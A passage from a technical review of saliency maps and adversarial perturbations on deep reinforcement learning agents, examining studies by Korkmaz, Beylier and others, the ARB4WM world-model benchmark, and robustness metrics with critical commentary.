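This matters for the IS because a reward map marks what the agent needs to see to keep its reward, but can omit things that could mislead it. Removing the yellow line does no harm, but moving it to the other side of the lane might. Such an attack would have a low IS with the reward map and a high one with the action map, so an analyst who used only the reward map would wrongly conclude that the attack had missed the important features. The reward map is more useful when a perturbation slightly changes the steering but leaves the right-hand line and the return intact.

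Reward maps are also rare and take a lot of work to produce. Saulières lists ten works that explain an action by the reward it is expected to bring. Eight of them split the reward into types, such as speed and safety, and compare two actions on each type. This shows what the agent stands to gain, but does not by itself produce a heat map. The method of Yang and colleagues produces one, but it requires training a second network in a simulator that can return to any chosen state.

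### How maps change during training

A saliency map describes a network with one particular set of weights, and training changes those weights. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed these changes by adding up the saliency inside each object on the screen. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For an object $o$ that covers the pixels $P_o$, their attention profile is

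$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R_p^{(k)}(x).$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the last hidden layer to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit. $S$ contains the units that account for 90% of the relevance. The set of frames $X$ stays the same throughout training, so a change in the profile must come from the network.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, saliency shifted in all of them from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but stayed near 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. QR-DQN still reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, roughly 400 points.

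The difference predicted which agents would do worse when Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of them. This is better evidence than most saliency studies offer, because it includes a test of the agents' behaviour. However, the study compares only two families of algorithms, which differ in many other ways. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. Another possible reason is that action values have to account for the points still available from the remaining bricks, while action probabilities do not.

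The reward function also affected the maps. In a custom version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, saliency was concentrated on the rewarded ball, but the unrewarded ball still received some, and agents sometimes chose it in a choice test. When each return of the second ball also earned a reward, that ball received more saliency and agents chose it more often. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preference. An attacker could therefore exploit an object unrelated to the reward, and a map of only the rewarded features would not reveal it.

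Identical perturbations of two agents can therefore have different IS values because the agents learned from different algorithms or rewards, or because one trained for longer. The effects of adversarial training on the maps are a separate problem. The object profile can make comparisons between agents easier to read. An analyst can compute the share of a perturbation's squared length that falls on each object and compare it with that object's share of the saliency. For example, a perturbation with 50% of its squared length on the bricks matches the profile of a DQN agent much better than that of a PPO agent.

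Beylier and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated their main Atari and Pong comparisons with three other saliency methods, so the patterns do not depend on relevance propagation alone. However, the profile requires someone to label the objects in advance. A fake ball that an attack adds to an empty part of the screen has no label, and a profile computed on clean frames would count it as background.

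## Saliency measured on attacked and adversarially trained agents

Most of the saliency maps described so far come from ordinarily trained agents viewing clean frames. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared such agents with adversarially trained ones. The 2026 benchmark *ARB4WM* computed saliency maps while an attack was altering what the agents saw.

### Two maps of single-pixel changes

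Korkmaz used four Atari games. The standard agents learned with double DQN, a variant of DQN. The others learned with SA-DDQN, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The label "adversarially trained" fits these agents only loosely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found that simply adding perturbed observations to an agent's stored experience made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for how far the policy can shift when the observation moves within the permitted set $B(s)$. They justify the penalty with a bound on the value lost to the strongest attack:

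$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-V_{\min}(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. This bound, like those behind the attacks of Qiaoben and colleagues, is too loose to predict how much return an agent will lose.

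KMAP, the first of Korkmaz's two maps, sets one pixel at a time to zero. If $Z_{ij}(s)$ is the observation with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero, then

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q\big(s,\arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s),a)\big).$$

The network chooses an action from the altered observation, and $K$ is how far that action's value falls below the greedy action's value, with both values computed from the original observation. If the greedy action stays the same, $K$ is zero. If "up" is worth 5.0 and "stay" 4.8, and zeroing a pixel makes the agent stay, that pixel scores 0.2. KMAP resembles the cost $c_i$ defined earlier, but it uses the agent's own estimates of $Q$ instead of measured returns. This could matter for adversarially trained agents, because Korkmaz reported in a separate paper that their values for non-optimal actions are inaccurate.

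HMAP records the cross-entropy between the policies before and after the change:

$$H(i,j)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid Z_{ij}(s))$$

The probabilities come from a softmax of the action values. Both algorithms add to a running total for each pixel, presumably over the states of the test episodes.

Korkmaz summarises each map with two numbers. One is the sparsity ratio $\lVert K\rVert_1/\lVert K\rVert_2$, which is the sum of the entries divided by the map's Euclidean length. A map with $k$ equal entries and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of $\sqrt{k}$, so the squared ratio gives an equivalent number of pixels. The other number is the entropy of the map after a softmax, where a low value means that a few pixels dominate. These are the KMAP results, with the equivalent pixel numbers added:

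| Game | Sparsity ratio, standard → adversarial | Equivalent pixels | Softmax entropy, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 → 20.5 | 2,887 → 419 | 8.83 → 0.08 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 → 4.9 | 1,475 → 24 | 0.006 → about 0 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 → 11.3 | 1,099 → 128 | 1.23 → 0.70 |
| Pong | 49.8 → 1.95 | 2,480 → 4 | 8.86 → 8.57 |

KMAP was sparser for the adversarially trained agent in every game. The averages cover ten episodes per agent, but Korkmaz does not report repeating the measurements with separately trained agents, so some of the differences may be specific to these networks.

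### How to read the numbers

HMAP provides very little information here because its maps are nearly flat. A completely flat map of 84 × 84 pixels has a sparsity ratio of $\sqrt{7056}=84$ and a softmax entropy of $\ln 7056\approx 8.86$. HMAP's ratio was between 83.9 and 84.0 for all eight agents, and its entropy was 8.86 for six of them.

The ratio stays near 84 because, when the policy stays the same, cross-entropy equals the policy's own entropy, which is positive unless the agent is certain of its action. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A pixel with no effect then scores 1.03, and a pixel that swaps the first two probabilities, changing the greedy action, scores 1.13. If 100 pixels did this and the rest had no effect, the ratio would still be 83.99. Subtracting the policy's entropy from every score gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the ineffective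 pixels and 0.10 for the other 100, and the ratio drops to 10.

HMAP's softmax entropy is high because the differences between pixels are much smaller than 1. This constant has no effect on it, since a softmax cancels anything added equally to all pixels. The two exceptions are the adversarially trained agents in Freeway and BankHeist, with entropies of 0.57 and 0.54, although their ratios are still 83.92 and 84.00. This can happen when the running totals are large, because pixels can then differ by many units and still be almost equal in relative terms, while a softmax responds only to the absolute difference.

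KMAP's entropy depends on scale in the same way. A map with one pixel at 1 and the rest at 0 has a softmax entropy of 8.86, almost the same as a flat map. Multiplying the map by 20 lowers the entropy to 0.0003. The scale of the action values varies with the game and the training, so these entropies can't be compared between agents. For the adversarially trained Pong agent, the sparsity ratio is equivalent to 4 pixels and the entropy to about 5,250. The ratio is the better measure because multiplying the map by a constant does not change it.

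A low ratio can still be misleading. If one pixel causes a loss of 10 and 2,000 others cause a loss of 0.001 each, the ratio is 1.2, even though 2,001 pixels can change the action. Counting those pixels would also be useful.

Like the sensitivity scores of single squares, KMAP misses pixels that matter only in combination. It can omit the whole ball in Pong if zeroing any one of the ball's pixels leaves enough of it visible. It also misses pixels that are already black, because zeroing them changes nothing.

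These weaknesses affect the interpretability score (IS) differently. Its mask usually contains the top 30% of pixels, so only their ranking by saliency matters, and HMAP's constant does no harm. With KMAP, the score can fail completely, because if more than 70% of the map's pixels are zero, the threshold is also zero, the mask includes every pixel, and any perturbation has an IS of 1. An analyst using KMAP can avoid this by including only nonzero pixels in the mask.

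### Where the sensitivity moves

Korkmaz also compared the heat maps by eye. In Freeway, the standard agent's KMAP highlighted the part of the screen where the agent plays, while the adversarially trained agent's map showed a regular grid. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to a small patch, located at the fuel gauge for the standard agent and a few pixels away for the adversarially trained one. In RoadRunner, the standard agent's map highlighted a few rows, while the adversarially trained agent's map highlighted a single column.

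Korkmaz hypothesises from the Freeway maps that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter to its policy. The RoadRunner results fit this hypothesis poorly. The standard agent's sensitive rows were in a part of the screen the agent cannot reach, so the separation already existed in that game without adversarial training.

Korkmaz also studied actual attacks, using the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest perturbation that changed the agent's greedy action, and kept only perturbations that changed every pixel by less than 1/255. Korkmaz then used a Fourier transform to break each perturbation into waves. Low frequencies correspond to broad, smooth changes in brightness, and high frequencies to fine patterns that vary from one pixel to the next. For each frequency $f$, Korkmaz added up the energy of all waves for which the higher of the horizontal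 and vertical frequencies was $f$, and averaged the result over the perturbations. In Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, the perturbations for adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies.

This is compatible with the sparse KMAPs, even though a single isolated pixel has equal energy at all frequencies, because the two tests change the input differently. KMAP changes one pixel by up to its full brightness, while the attack can change all 7,056 pixels by a tiny amount. An agent can resist most single-pixel changes and still be vulnerable to a smooth pattern spread across the screen. A KMAP therefore does not show where the smallest successful attack will perturb the input.

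The Fourier comparison includes only successful perturbations, which creates a selection problem. If adversarially trained agents resist attacks in most states and fail in a few unusual ones, the two averages describe different kinds of state. Korkmaz also writes that these attacks overcame the certified defence of Zhang, Chen and colleagues within its certified bound. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues report certification as the share of actions guaranteed not to change, so an attack that succeeds in a state without that guarantee does not contradict it.

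### Why adversarial training may produce sparse maps

Adversarially trained image classifiers also have sparse saliency maps, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, from October 2026, offers a mathematical reason. Under the linear, or first-order, approximation behind FGSM, an attacker who may change every input value by at most $\epsilon$ can change a score $f$ by up to

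$$\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|=\epsilon\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1.$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the $L_1$ norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, and statisticians have long used $L_1$ penalties to push unneeded weights to zero. The paper proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, minimises

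$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the complexity of the network. The proof uses a training objective that is identical to ordinary adversarial training only for certain loss functions, but the two gave similar results in experiments.

The experiments measured sparsity with Hoyer's formula, $(\sqrt d-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2)/(\sqrt d-1)$, where $d$ is the number of entries. It rescales the ratio in Korkmaz's measure so that 0 means all entries have equal magnitude and 1 means only one is nonzero. For small networks that distinguish frogs from ships, adversarial training raised sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20. On the same scale, the sparsity of KMAP rises from 0.41 to 0.99 in Pong and from 0.36 to 0.77 in Freeway. The agents' increases are much larger but not directly comparable,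 because KMAP sets every pixel that does not change the greedy action to exactly zero, while most of a classifier's gradients are only close to zero.

The theory is a plausible explanation for the agents too. SA-DDQN penalises policy shifts under the same kind of bound, so to a first approximation it should also penalise the $L_1$ norm of the gradients. But KMAP could also become sparse because training widens the gap between the best action and the others. Fewer single pixels could then change the greedy action, even if the gradients kept the same shape. Plotting the agents' gradients alongside their KMAPs would help distinguish these explanations.

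Training classifiers against an attacker with an $L_2$ limit instead of an $L_\infty$ limit still affected their accuracy under attack and the size of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also had little effect on sparsity. A more direct test for agents would be to train them against an $L_2$-limited attacker, which should not make their maps sparser if the same mechanism is at work. Korkmaz's robust agents all trained against an $L_\infty$ bound, so they don't test this prediction.

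### Training agents to have sparse gradients

An earlier study approached the link from the other side by training agents to have clean saliency maps and then testing their robustness. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, mainly wanted maps fast enough for driving. In their set-up, a blur-based map took 0.97 seconds per frame, while a gradient map took 0.002 seconds but was too noisy to read. They therefore trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ whose gradient maps would resemble the blur-based maps of the original policy $\pi_t$:

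$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf{1}[M^{t}_{p,i}\le\lambda]\,M^{\theta}_{g,i}\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$M^t_p$ is the original policy's blur-based map and $M^\theta_g$ is the new policy's gradient map, both with a maximum of 1. The first term penalises gradients at pixels where blurring had little effect on the original policy, with a threshold $\lambda$ of 0.1. The second term is policy distillation, which trains the new policy to choose actions like the original.

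In a small grid game, a red agent has to pick up a green object. Xing and colleagues counted saliency on the agent and the object as important and saliency on empty squares as unimportant. After training, the average unimportant saliency per map fell from 278 to 0, and the important saliency rose from 56 to 73. This shows that the training worked, but it is a weak test of the explanation because the loss function penalised saliency in places such as empty squares.

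Xing and colleagues found that the new policies kept much more of their reward in the grid game and a driving simulator when attacked with FGSM, PGD, a variant of FGSM with momentum, and an attack that maximises the change in the policy. Distillation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

Because $M^\theta_g$ is divided by its largest value, the penalty depends on the shape of the gradient map, not its overall size. This makes the experiment unusually close to a test of sparsity itself. However, the absolute size of the gradients may also have changed, and Xing and colleagues do not report it. All four attacks also rely on gradients, and training that flattens gradients can hide a network's weaknesses from such attacks without removing them. An attack that does not use the victim's gradients would have been a useful check. The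 method is now mainly of historical interest.

### What sparsity says about robustness

In the first-order formula, vulnerability to an $L_\infty$ attack depends on the total size of the gradients, while the sparsity ratio measures only how that total is distributed. Sparsity therefore implies robustness only if the maps being compared have the same Euclidean length. In an invented example, two agents each have a gradient for the gap between their two best actions. The first agent's gradient is 1 at each of 100 pixels and zero elsewhere, and the second's is 0.005 at all 7,056 pixels. With an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, an attack can shift the first agent's gap by 0.39 and the second's by only 0.14. The first agent has a ratio of 10 and the second a ratio of 84, so the sparser agent is more vulnerable.

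An agent can also be robust because its actions depend little on its observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under attack. A random policy still earns some reward, which false observations can't reduce. Its saliency map would be empty. A sparse map is therefore more informative alongside the agent's return on clean frames.

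How robust an agent appears also depends on the attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested simulated walking bodies with two attacks. MaxDiff maximises the change in the policy at each step. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to choose a direction to push the action probabilities, then computes the perturbation that pushes them furthest in that direction. The robust agents in the table were trained with SA-PPO, the counterpart of SA-DDQN for policy-learning agents. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes.

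| Body | Training | No attack | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,167 | 1,410 | 160 |
| Hopper | Robust | 3,705 | 2,652 | 856 |
| Walker | Standard | 4,472 | 2,869 | 804 |
| Walker | Robust | 4,487 | 3,668 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 7,117 | 1,836 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | Robust | 3,632 | 3,624 | 2,512 |

The robust Walker kept 82% of its reward under MaxDiff but only 23% under PA-AD, not much more than the standard agent. For HalfCheetah, robust training helped a lot under both attacks but cut the reward without an attack by about half. Anyone who claims that sparser maps go with greater robustness therefore has to specify the attack. Korkmaz's study does not report returns under attack, so it shows that SA-DDQN makes KMAPs sparser, but not that the sparser agents lose less return when attacked.

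### Attacks on world-model agents

The four agents in *ARB4WM* each use a world model, which is a learned simulation of the environment. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines these with information stored from earlier steps. The resulting internal state has a deterministic part $h_t$, which holds the memory, and a random part $z_t$. One network chooses the action from this state, and another estimates the state's value. The model also predicts $z_t$ from the past alone, which gives the prior $p(z_t)$, while the posterior $q(z_t)$ takes the new image into account. During training, the agent practises on sequences it generates with these predictions.

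This structure gives an attacker more to aim at than the action. Zhang, Tan and colleagues define five objectives and maximise each one with FGSM or ten-step PGD, using full access to the network. They measure robustness by return. For each agent and task, they plot the return $R(\epsilon)$ against the size of the perturbation, take the area under the curve, and normalise it:

$$\mathrm{nAUC}=\frac{1}{(\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0)\,C_B}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\epsilon_k)+R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}(\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k)$$

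If the return falls in a straight line from 900 to 100 and $C_B$ is 1,000, the score is 0.5. The score measures the loss in return directly, whereas the performance-difference identity divides that loss among individual actions.

R2-Dreamer is the most robust of the four agents. The table shows its scores on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which includes balancing and walking tasks. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

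| Objective | What the attack increases | MetaWorld | DMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing in particular | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Policy divergence | Distance between the normal and attacked action distributions | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Policy entropy | Randomness of the action | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Value suppression | $-V$, so the estimated value falls | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Latent drift | Squared distance of $z_t$ and $h_t$ from their clean values | 0.597 | 0.391 |
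| Dynamics consistency | Divergence of the posterior $q(z_t)$ from the prior $p(z_t)$ | 0.651 | 0.421 |

Value suppression was the strongest attack in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and policy entropy was the strongest in 28. Neither is designed to promote a particular action, and the last two objectives in the table do not refer to actions or values at all. The promotion-suppression ratio (PSR) can still be computed from the agent's outputs under such an attack, but it would describe a side effect rather than the intended effect. A measure of how far the agent's internal state has moved would reflect the attack's mechanism more closely.

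Zhang, Tan and colleagues call the robustness score clean-normalised, but its divisor, $C_B$, is fixed at 1,000 for DMC and 1 for MetaWorld rather than set to the agent's own score without an attack. Dreamer-Pro averages 859 on the DMC tasks without an attack, so it would score only about 0.86 even if attacks did not reduce its return. The published averages for each agent also include scores under random noise. Excluding these lowers R2-Dreamer's average from 0.612 to 0.560 on MetaWorld and from 0.452 to 0.379 on DMC.

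### Saliency in a single frame

*ARB4WM* also tests whether attacks change which parts of the image matter to the agent. The saliency results come from one frame, the 20th frame of a run of Reacher Easy, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. Zhang, Tan and colleagues covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how far the mean action moved, on the clean frame and under each of the five attacks. They scaled the map $S$ so that it adds up to 1 and computed three numbers:

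- the target ratio, which is the share of the saliency inside the target region;
- the centre distance, from the map's centre of mass to the target, in pixels;
- the entropy $-\sum S\log S$, which is higher when the saliency is more spread out.

The attacked values below are averages over the five attacks.

| Agent | Target ratio, clean → attacked | Centre distance, clean → attacked | Entropy, clean → attacked |
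|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.030 → 0.018 | 12.2 → 14.1 | 0.980 → 0.981 |
| Dreamer | 0.034 → 0.021 | 15.3 → 14.3 | 0.979 → 0.978 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.035 → 0.025 | 14.6 → 13.4 | 0.982 → 0.987 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.037 → 0.028 | 10.9 → 13.7 | 0.986 → 0.989 |

The target's share of the saliency fell for all four agents, by about a third on average. The centre of mass moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two.

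The entropies suggest that the maps were almost flat to begin with. For an image of 64 × 64 pixels, the formula has a maximum of $\ln 4096\approx 8.32$, so values near 0.98 must be fractions of that maximum if the maps look like the published pictures. A map spread evenly over about 85% of the image would have an entropy of 98% of the maximum. The centre of mass of such a map lies near the middle of the image whichever part of the image the agent relies on, so the centre distance partly measures how far the target is from the middle. A flat-map baseline, like the one for the IS, would make all three numbers easier to interpret.

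The target ratio is also higher for the less robust agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues rank R2-Dreamer as the most robust overall, followed by Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, and the target ratio rises in that order both on the clean frame and under attack. With four agents and one frame this may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that robust agents keep their saliency on the target.

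Similarly, large shifts in saliency evidently need not come from the attacks that reduce return the most. The dynamics-consistency attack moved the centre of mass furthest from the target, by 0.94 pixels on average, but it was the strongest attack in only 4 of the 80 combinations. On Reacher Easy itself, its perturbations were the least effective when transferred to other agents.

A single frame could hardly show the effect on return. In a separate test on four DMC tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 when value suppression perturbed every frame, but 0.940 when it perturbed only every sixth. Most of the damage thus requires many perturbed frames, and the saliency experiment does not measure what happens after frame 20. Zhang, Tan and colleagues treat the maps as complementary evidence and the return-based score as the main measure. Their sample is small, but Beylier and colleagues note that saliency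 studies of agents typically examine a few states of a single trained agent.

Covering a patch of an attacked frame hides both part of the scene and part of the perturbation. If the action changes, the agent may have needed to see what was there, or the perturbation there may have been misleading it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues interpret the maps as showing which image regions the policy relies on under attack, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes. The PSR's procedure can help because it removes the perturbation from a square and leaves the scene visible. Running both tests on the same squares would show how much of the apparent shift in saliency comes from the perturbation itself.

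## Perturbation directions and internal activations

A saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to an agent, but not which pixels an attack brightens or darkens, or whether the same pattern would work again in the next frame. A perturbation to a stack of four Pong frames is a vector with 28,224 dimensions. Its length is the size of the perturbation and its direction is the pattern. An analyst can compare directions between frames, games and agents, which is hard to do with pictures.

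### One direction for many frames

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, tested whether a direction computed in one state also harms the agent in other states. A vector $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction if adding $\epsilon v$ to every observation greatly lowers the expected return, while adding a random vector of the same length hardly lowers it. The definition uses return because a changed action is not necessarily a bad one.

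Random vectors are weak attacks on an observation with 28,224 dimensions because they are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. A random vector's component along a fixed direction is typically $1/\sqrt{28{,}224}=1/168$ of its length. If an agent were vulnerable along only one direction, random noise would have to be about 168 times as long as an attack in that direction to push the observation equally far along it.

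Korkmaz motivates the idea with a linear policy, which multiplies the observation by a weight vector $w_a$ for each action and picks the action with the highest score. Adding a multiple of $w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by the same amount in every state, so the policy's weak directions are shared across states. The experiments show how far this holds for trained networks.

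The agents learned six Atari games with double DQN. Two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and EAD, a variant that produces sparser perturbations, each generated a small perturbation that changed the agent's action in one state. Korkmaz rescaled this perturbation to a length at which Gaussian noise did little harm. The impact of a perturbation is the fall in score divided by the gap between the normal score and the score of an agent that always takes the worst action. Each table cell gives the impact averaged over ten episodes, with EAD first and Carlini–Wagner second.

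| Game | New direction for each frame | Direction from one state | Direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.03 |
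| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.05 |

In four of the six games, one fixed direction computed with EAD did clearly more harm than a new direction for each frame. An attack that recomputes the direction each time finds the nearest change of action, which may be harmless. In JamesBond, the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so it could not jump far enough to clear the obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction kept the agent stuck in a state it could probably have left by taking almost any other action. Wu and colleagues describe another study in which a constant perturbation lowered performance more than perturbations computed frame by frame.

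Directions found with the Carlini–Wagner attack transfer less well. In BankHeist and JamesBond, a direction computed from one state did about as little harm as noise, and a direction from another game failed in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Whether a direction is shared therefore depends on the attack used to find it. Sparsity may be one reason. For the same $L_2$ length, a perturbation that changes 100 values changes each one about 17 times as much as a perturbation that changes all 28,224. That may be enough to create a shape that the network detects as an object.

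### What a shared direction implies

Korkmaz interprets shared directions as evidence of non-robust features, an idea from Ilyas and colleagues' work on classifiers. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can create or erase. Because the pattern improves predictions, training does not discourage the model from using it.

For an agent, the best evidence is a perturbation that leads to the same action from many different states, because the network then seems to use the pattern as evidence for that action. Korkmaz recorded how often the perturbation changed the agent's action from $a$ to $b$. In CrazyClimber, 71% of all changes were to one action, compared with 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% were to the two actions that move the player directly left, whereas an even spread across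 the game's 18 actions would have given those two about 11%. These counts identify the actions that a perturbation promotes, which an untargeted attack does not specify.

The same records show two effects of an attack. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the distribution of actions the agent would have chosen without the perturbation also changed a great deal during attacked episodes, because the attack had moved the agent into situations it would not normally meet. In the other three games, this distribution hardly changed, so the harm came more directly from the actions that the perturbation altered.

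None of this shows that the features are useful, which is half of the definition. A network may respond to a pattern that never helped it earn reward. A researcher could test usefulness by removing the pattern from all frames, training a new agent on them, and checking whether it does worse.

It is also unclear whether the directions come from the games. Korkmaz concludes that they are part of the learning environment, partly because they transfer between agents. In an appendix, Korkmaz applies one direction to four versions of double DQN in Pong, and the impact is 1.0 for each. But these versions differ in how they sample stored experience and combine values near the output, and they probably have similar convolutional layers. RoadRunner and Pong have few visible features in common, so when a direction from one game harms an agent in the other, the cause may have more to do with convolutional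 networks than with either game.

The Gaussian control cannot show whether the adversarial direction's spatial pattern matters, because Gaussian noise has no spatial structure. A better control would shuffle the direction's pixels, which keeps its length and sparsity but destroys the pattern. If the shuffled version did as much harm as the original, the pattern would not matter.

Directions from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained with SA-DDQN, a robust training method. A direction from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. A direction from an ordinary CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 0.55 on the robust RoadRunner agent and 0.66 on the robust Pong agent. SA-DDQN trains against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, whereas Korkmaz fixed the perturbation's $L_2$ length, so a sparse direction may change some pixels by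 more than the training covered.

Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of agent share "the exact same" directions. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that directions that harm one also harm the other. Two agents can be vulnerable to the same direction even if their most harmful directions differ, and the experiment did not measure the angle between those most harmful directions.

### Changes that ignore the agent

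An attacker may not need to compute a perturbation if many patterns can harm an agent. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with six ordinary image changes that require no access to the network. These were rotating the image, shifting it by a pixel or two, tilting its perspective, blurring it, adding compression artefacts, and changing its brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel $s$ with $\alpha s+\beta$.

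Korkmaz used LPIPS to measure how visible each change is. LPIPS passes the original and changed images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between their activations. Researchers have found that it matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. The table gives the impact on the score, with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

| Change | JamesBond | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
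| Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 (0.262) | 0.93 (0.271) | 0.57 (0.134) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.91 (0.011) | 0.95 (0.215) | 0.66 (0.105) |
| Blur | 0.64 (0.071) | 0.95 (0.144) | 0.59 (0.201) |
| Rotation | 0.64 (0.028) | 0.94 (0.042) | 0.58 (0.102) |
| Shift | 0.87 (0.065) | 0.94 (0.095) | 0.62 (0.117) |
| Compression artefacts | 0.88 (0.133) | 0.80 (0.225) | 0.58 (0.159) |
| Perspective | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.97 (0.042) | 0.62 (0.044) |

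In BankHeist and Pong, every change had an impact of at least 0.96. The ordinary changes are thus about as damaging as the computed attack, usually at a smaller perceptual distance. The JamesBond shift moved the picture by one pixel in one direction. The differences within TimePilot mean little because the standard errors range from 0.15 to 0.27.

Some of these changes are hard to call imperceptible. For Riverraid, $\alpha$ was 2.4 and $\beta$ was −275. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and the program sets negative values to zero, every pixel below about 115 turns black. "Direction" is also a loose term here, because adding the same brightness to every pixel is one fixed direction, but rotating a picture changes different pixels in every frame.

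An interpretability score (IS) would not help with the fixed brightness change, because a uniform change gets only the baseline score on any saliency map, regardless of its effect on the agent.

Korkmaz then applied the changes to agents trained with SA-DDQN and with RADIAL, a method that penalises overlap between the possible ranges of different action values. At the strengths in the table, nearly all the agents failed, so the results show little difference between them. The one large exception was blur in BankHeist, which had an impact of 0.003 on the robustly trained SA-DDQN agent and 0.98 on the ordinary agent.

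The evidence against robust training comes from varying the perturbation strength. When $\beta$ was between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent's play collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's score barely fell. Adversarially trained agents were also more vulnerable to rotation, contrast and compression artefacts over a wide range of strengths. This matters in practice because changes in light are more likely to affect camera input than computed perturbations are. However, ordinary agents are not more robust in general, as the blur result shows.

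Korkmaz suggests that training against fine, high-frequency patterns leaves agents more exposed to changes at other frequencies. The results for brightness changes fit this explanation, as does the earlier finding that attacks on robust agents have more of their energy at low frequencies. The results for compression artefacts fit less well, because compression mainly removes high frequencies, yet it too did more harm to the adversarially trained agents.

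### The main direction of instability

The first two studies measure harm, and they do not compare the directions themselves. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, does so with gradients. For each state $s_i$ in a set $S$, let $g_i$ be the direction in which a small change most quickly lowers the probability of the greedy action. The average of these gradients would be misleading because opposite ones cancel, so Korkmaz combines them in a matrix:

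$$\mathcal L(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^{\top}$$

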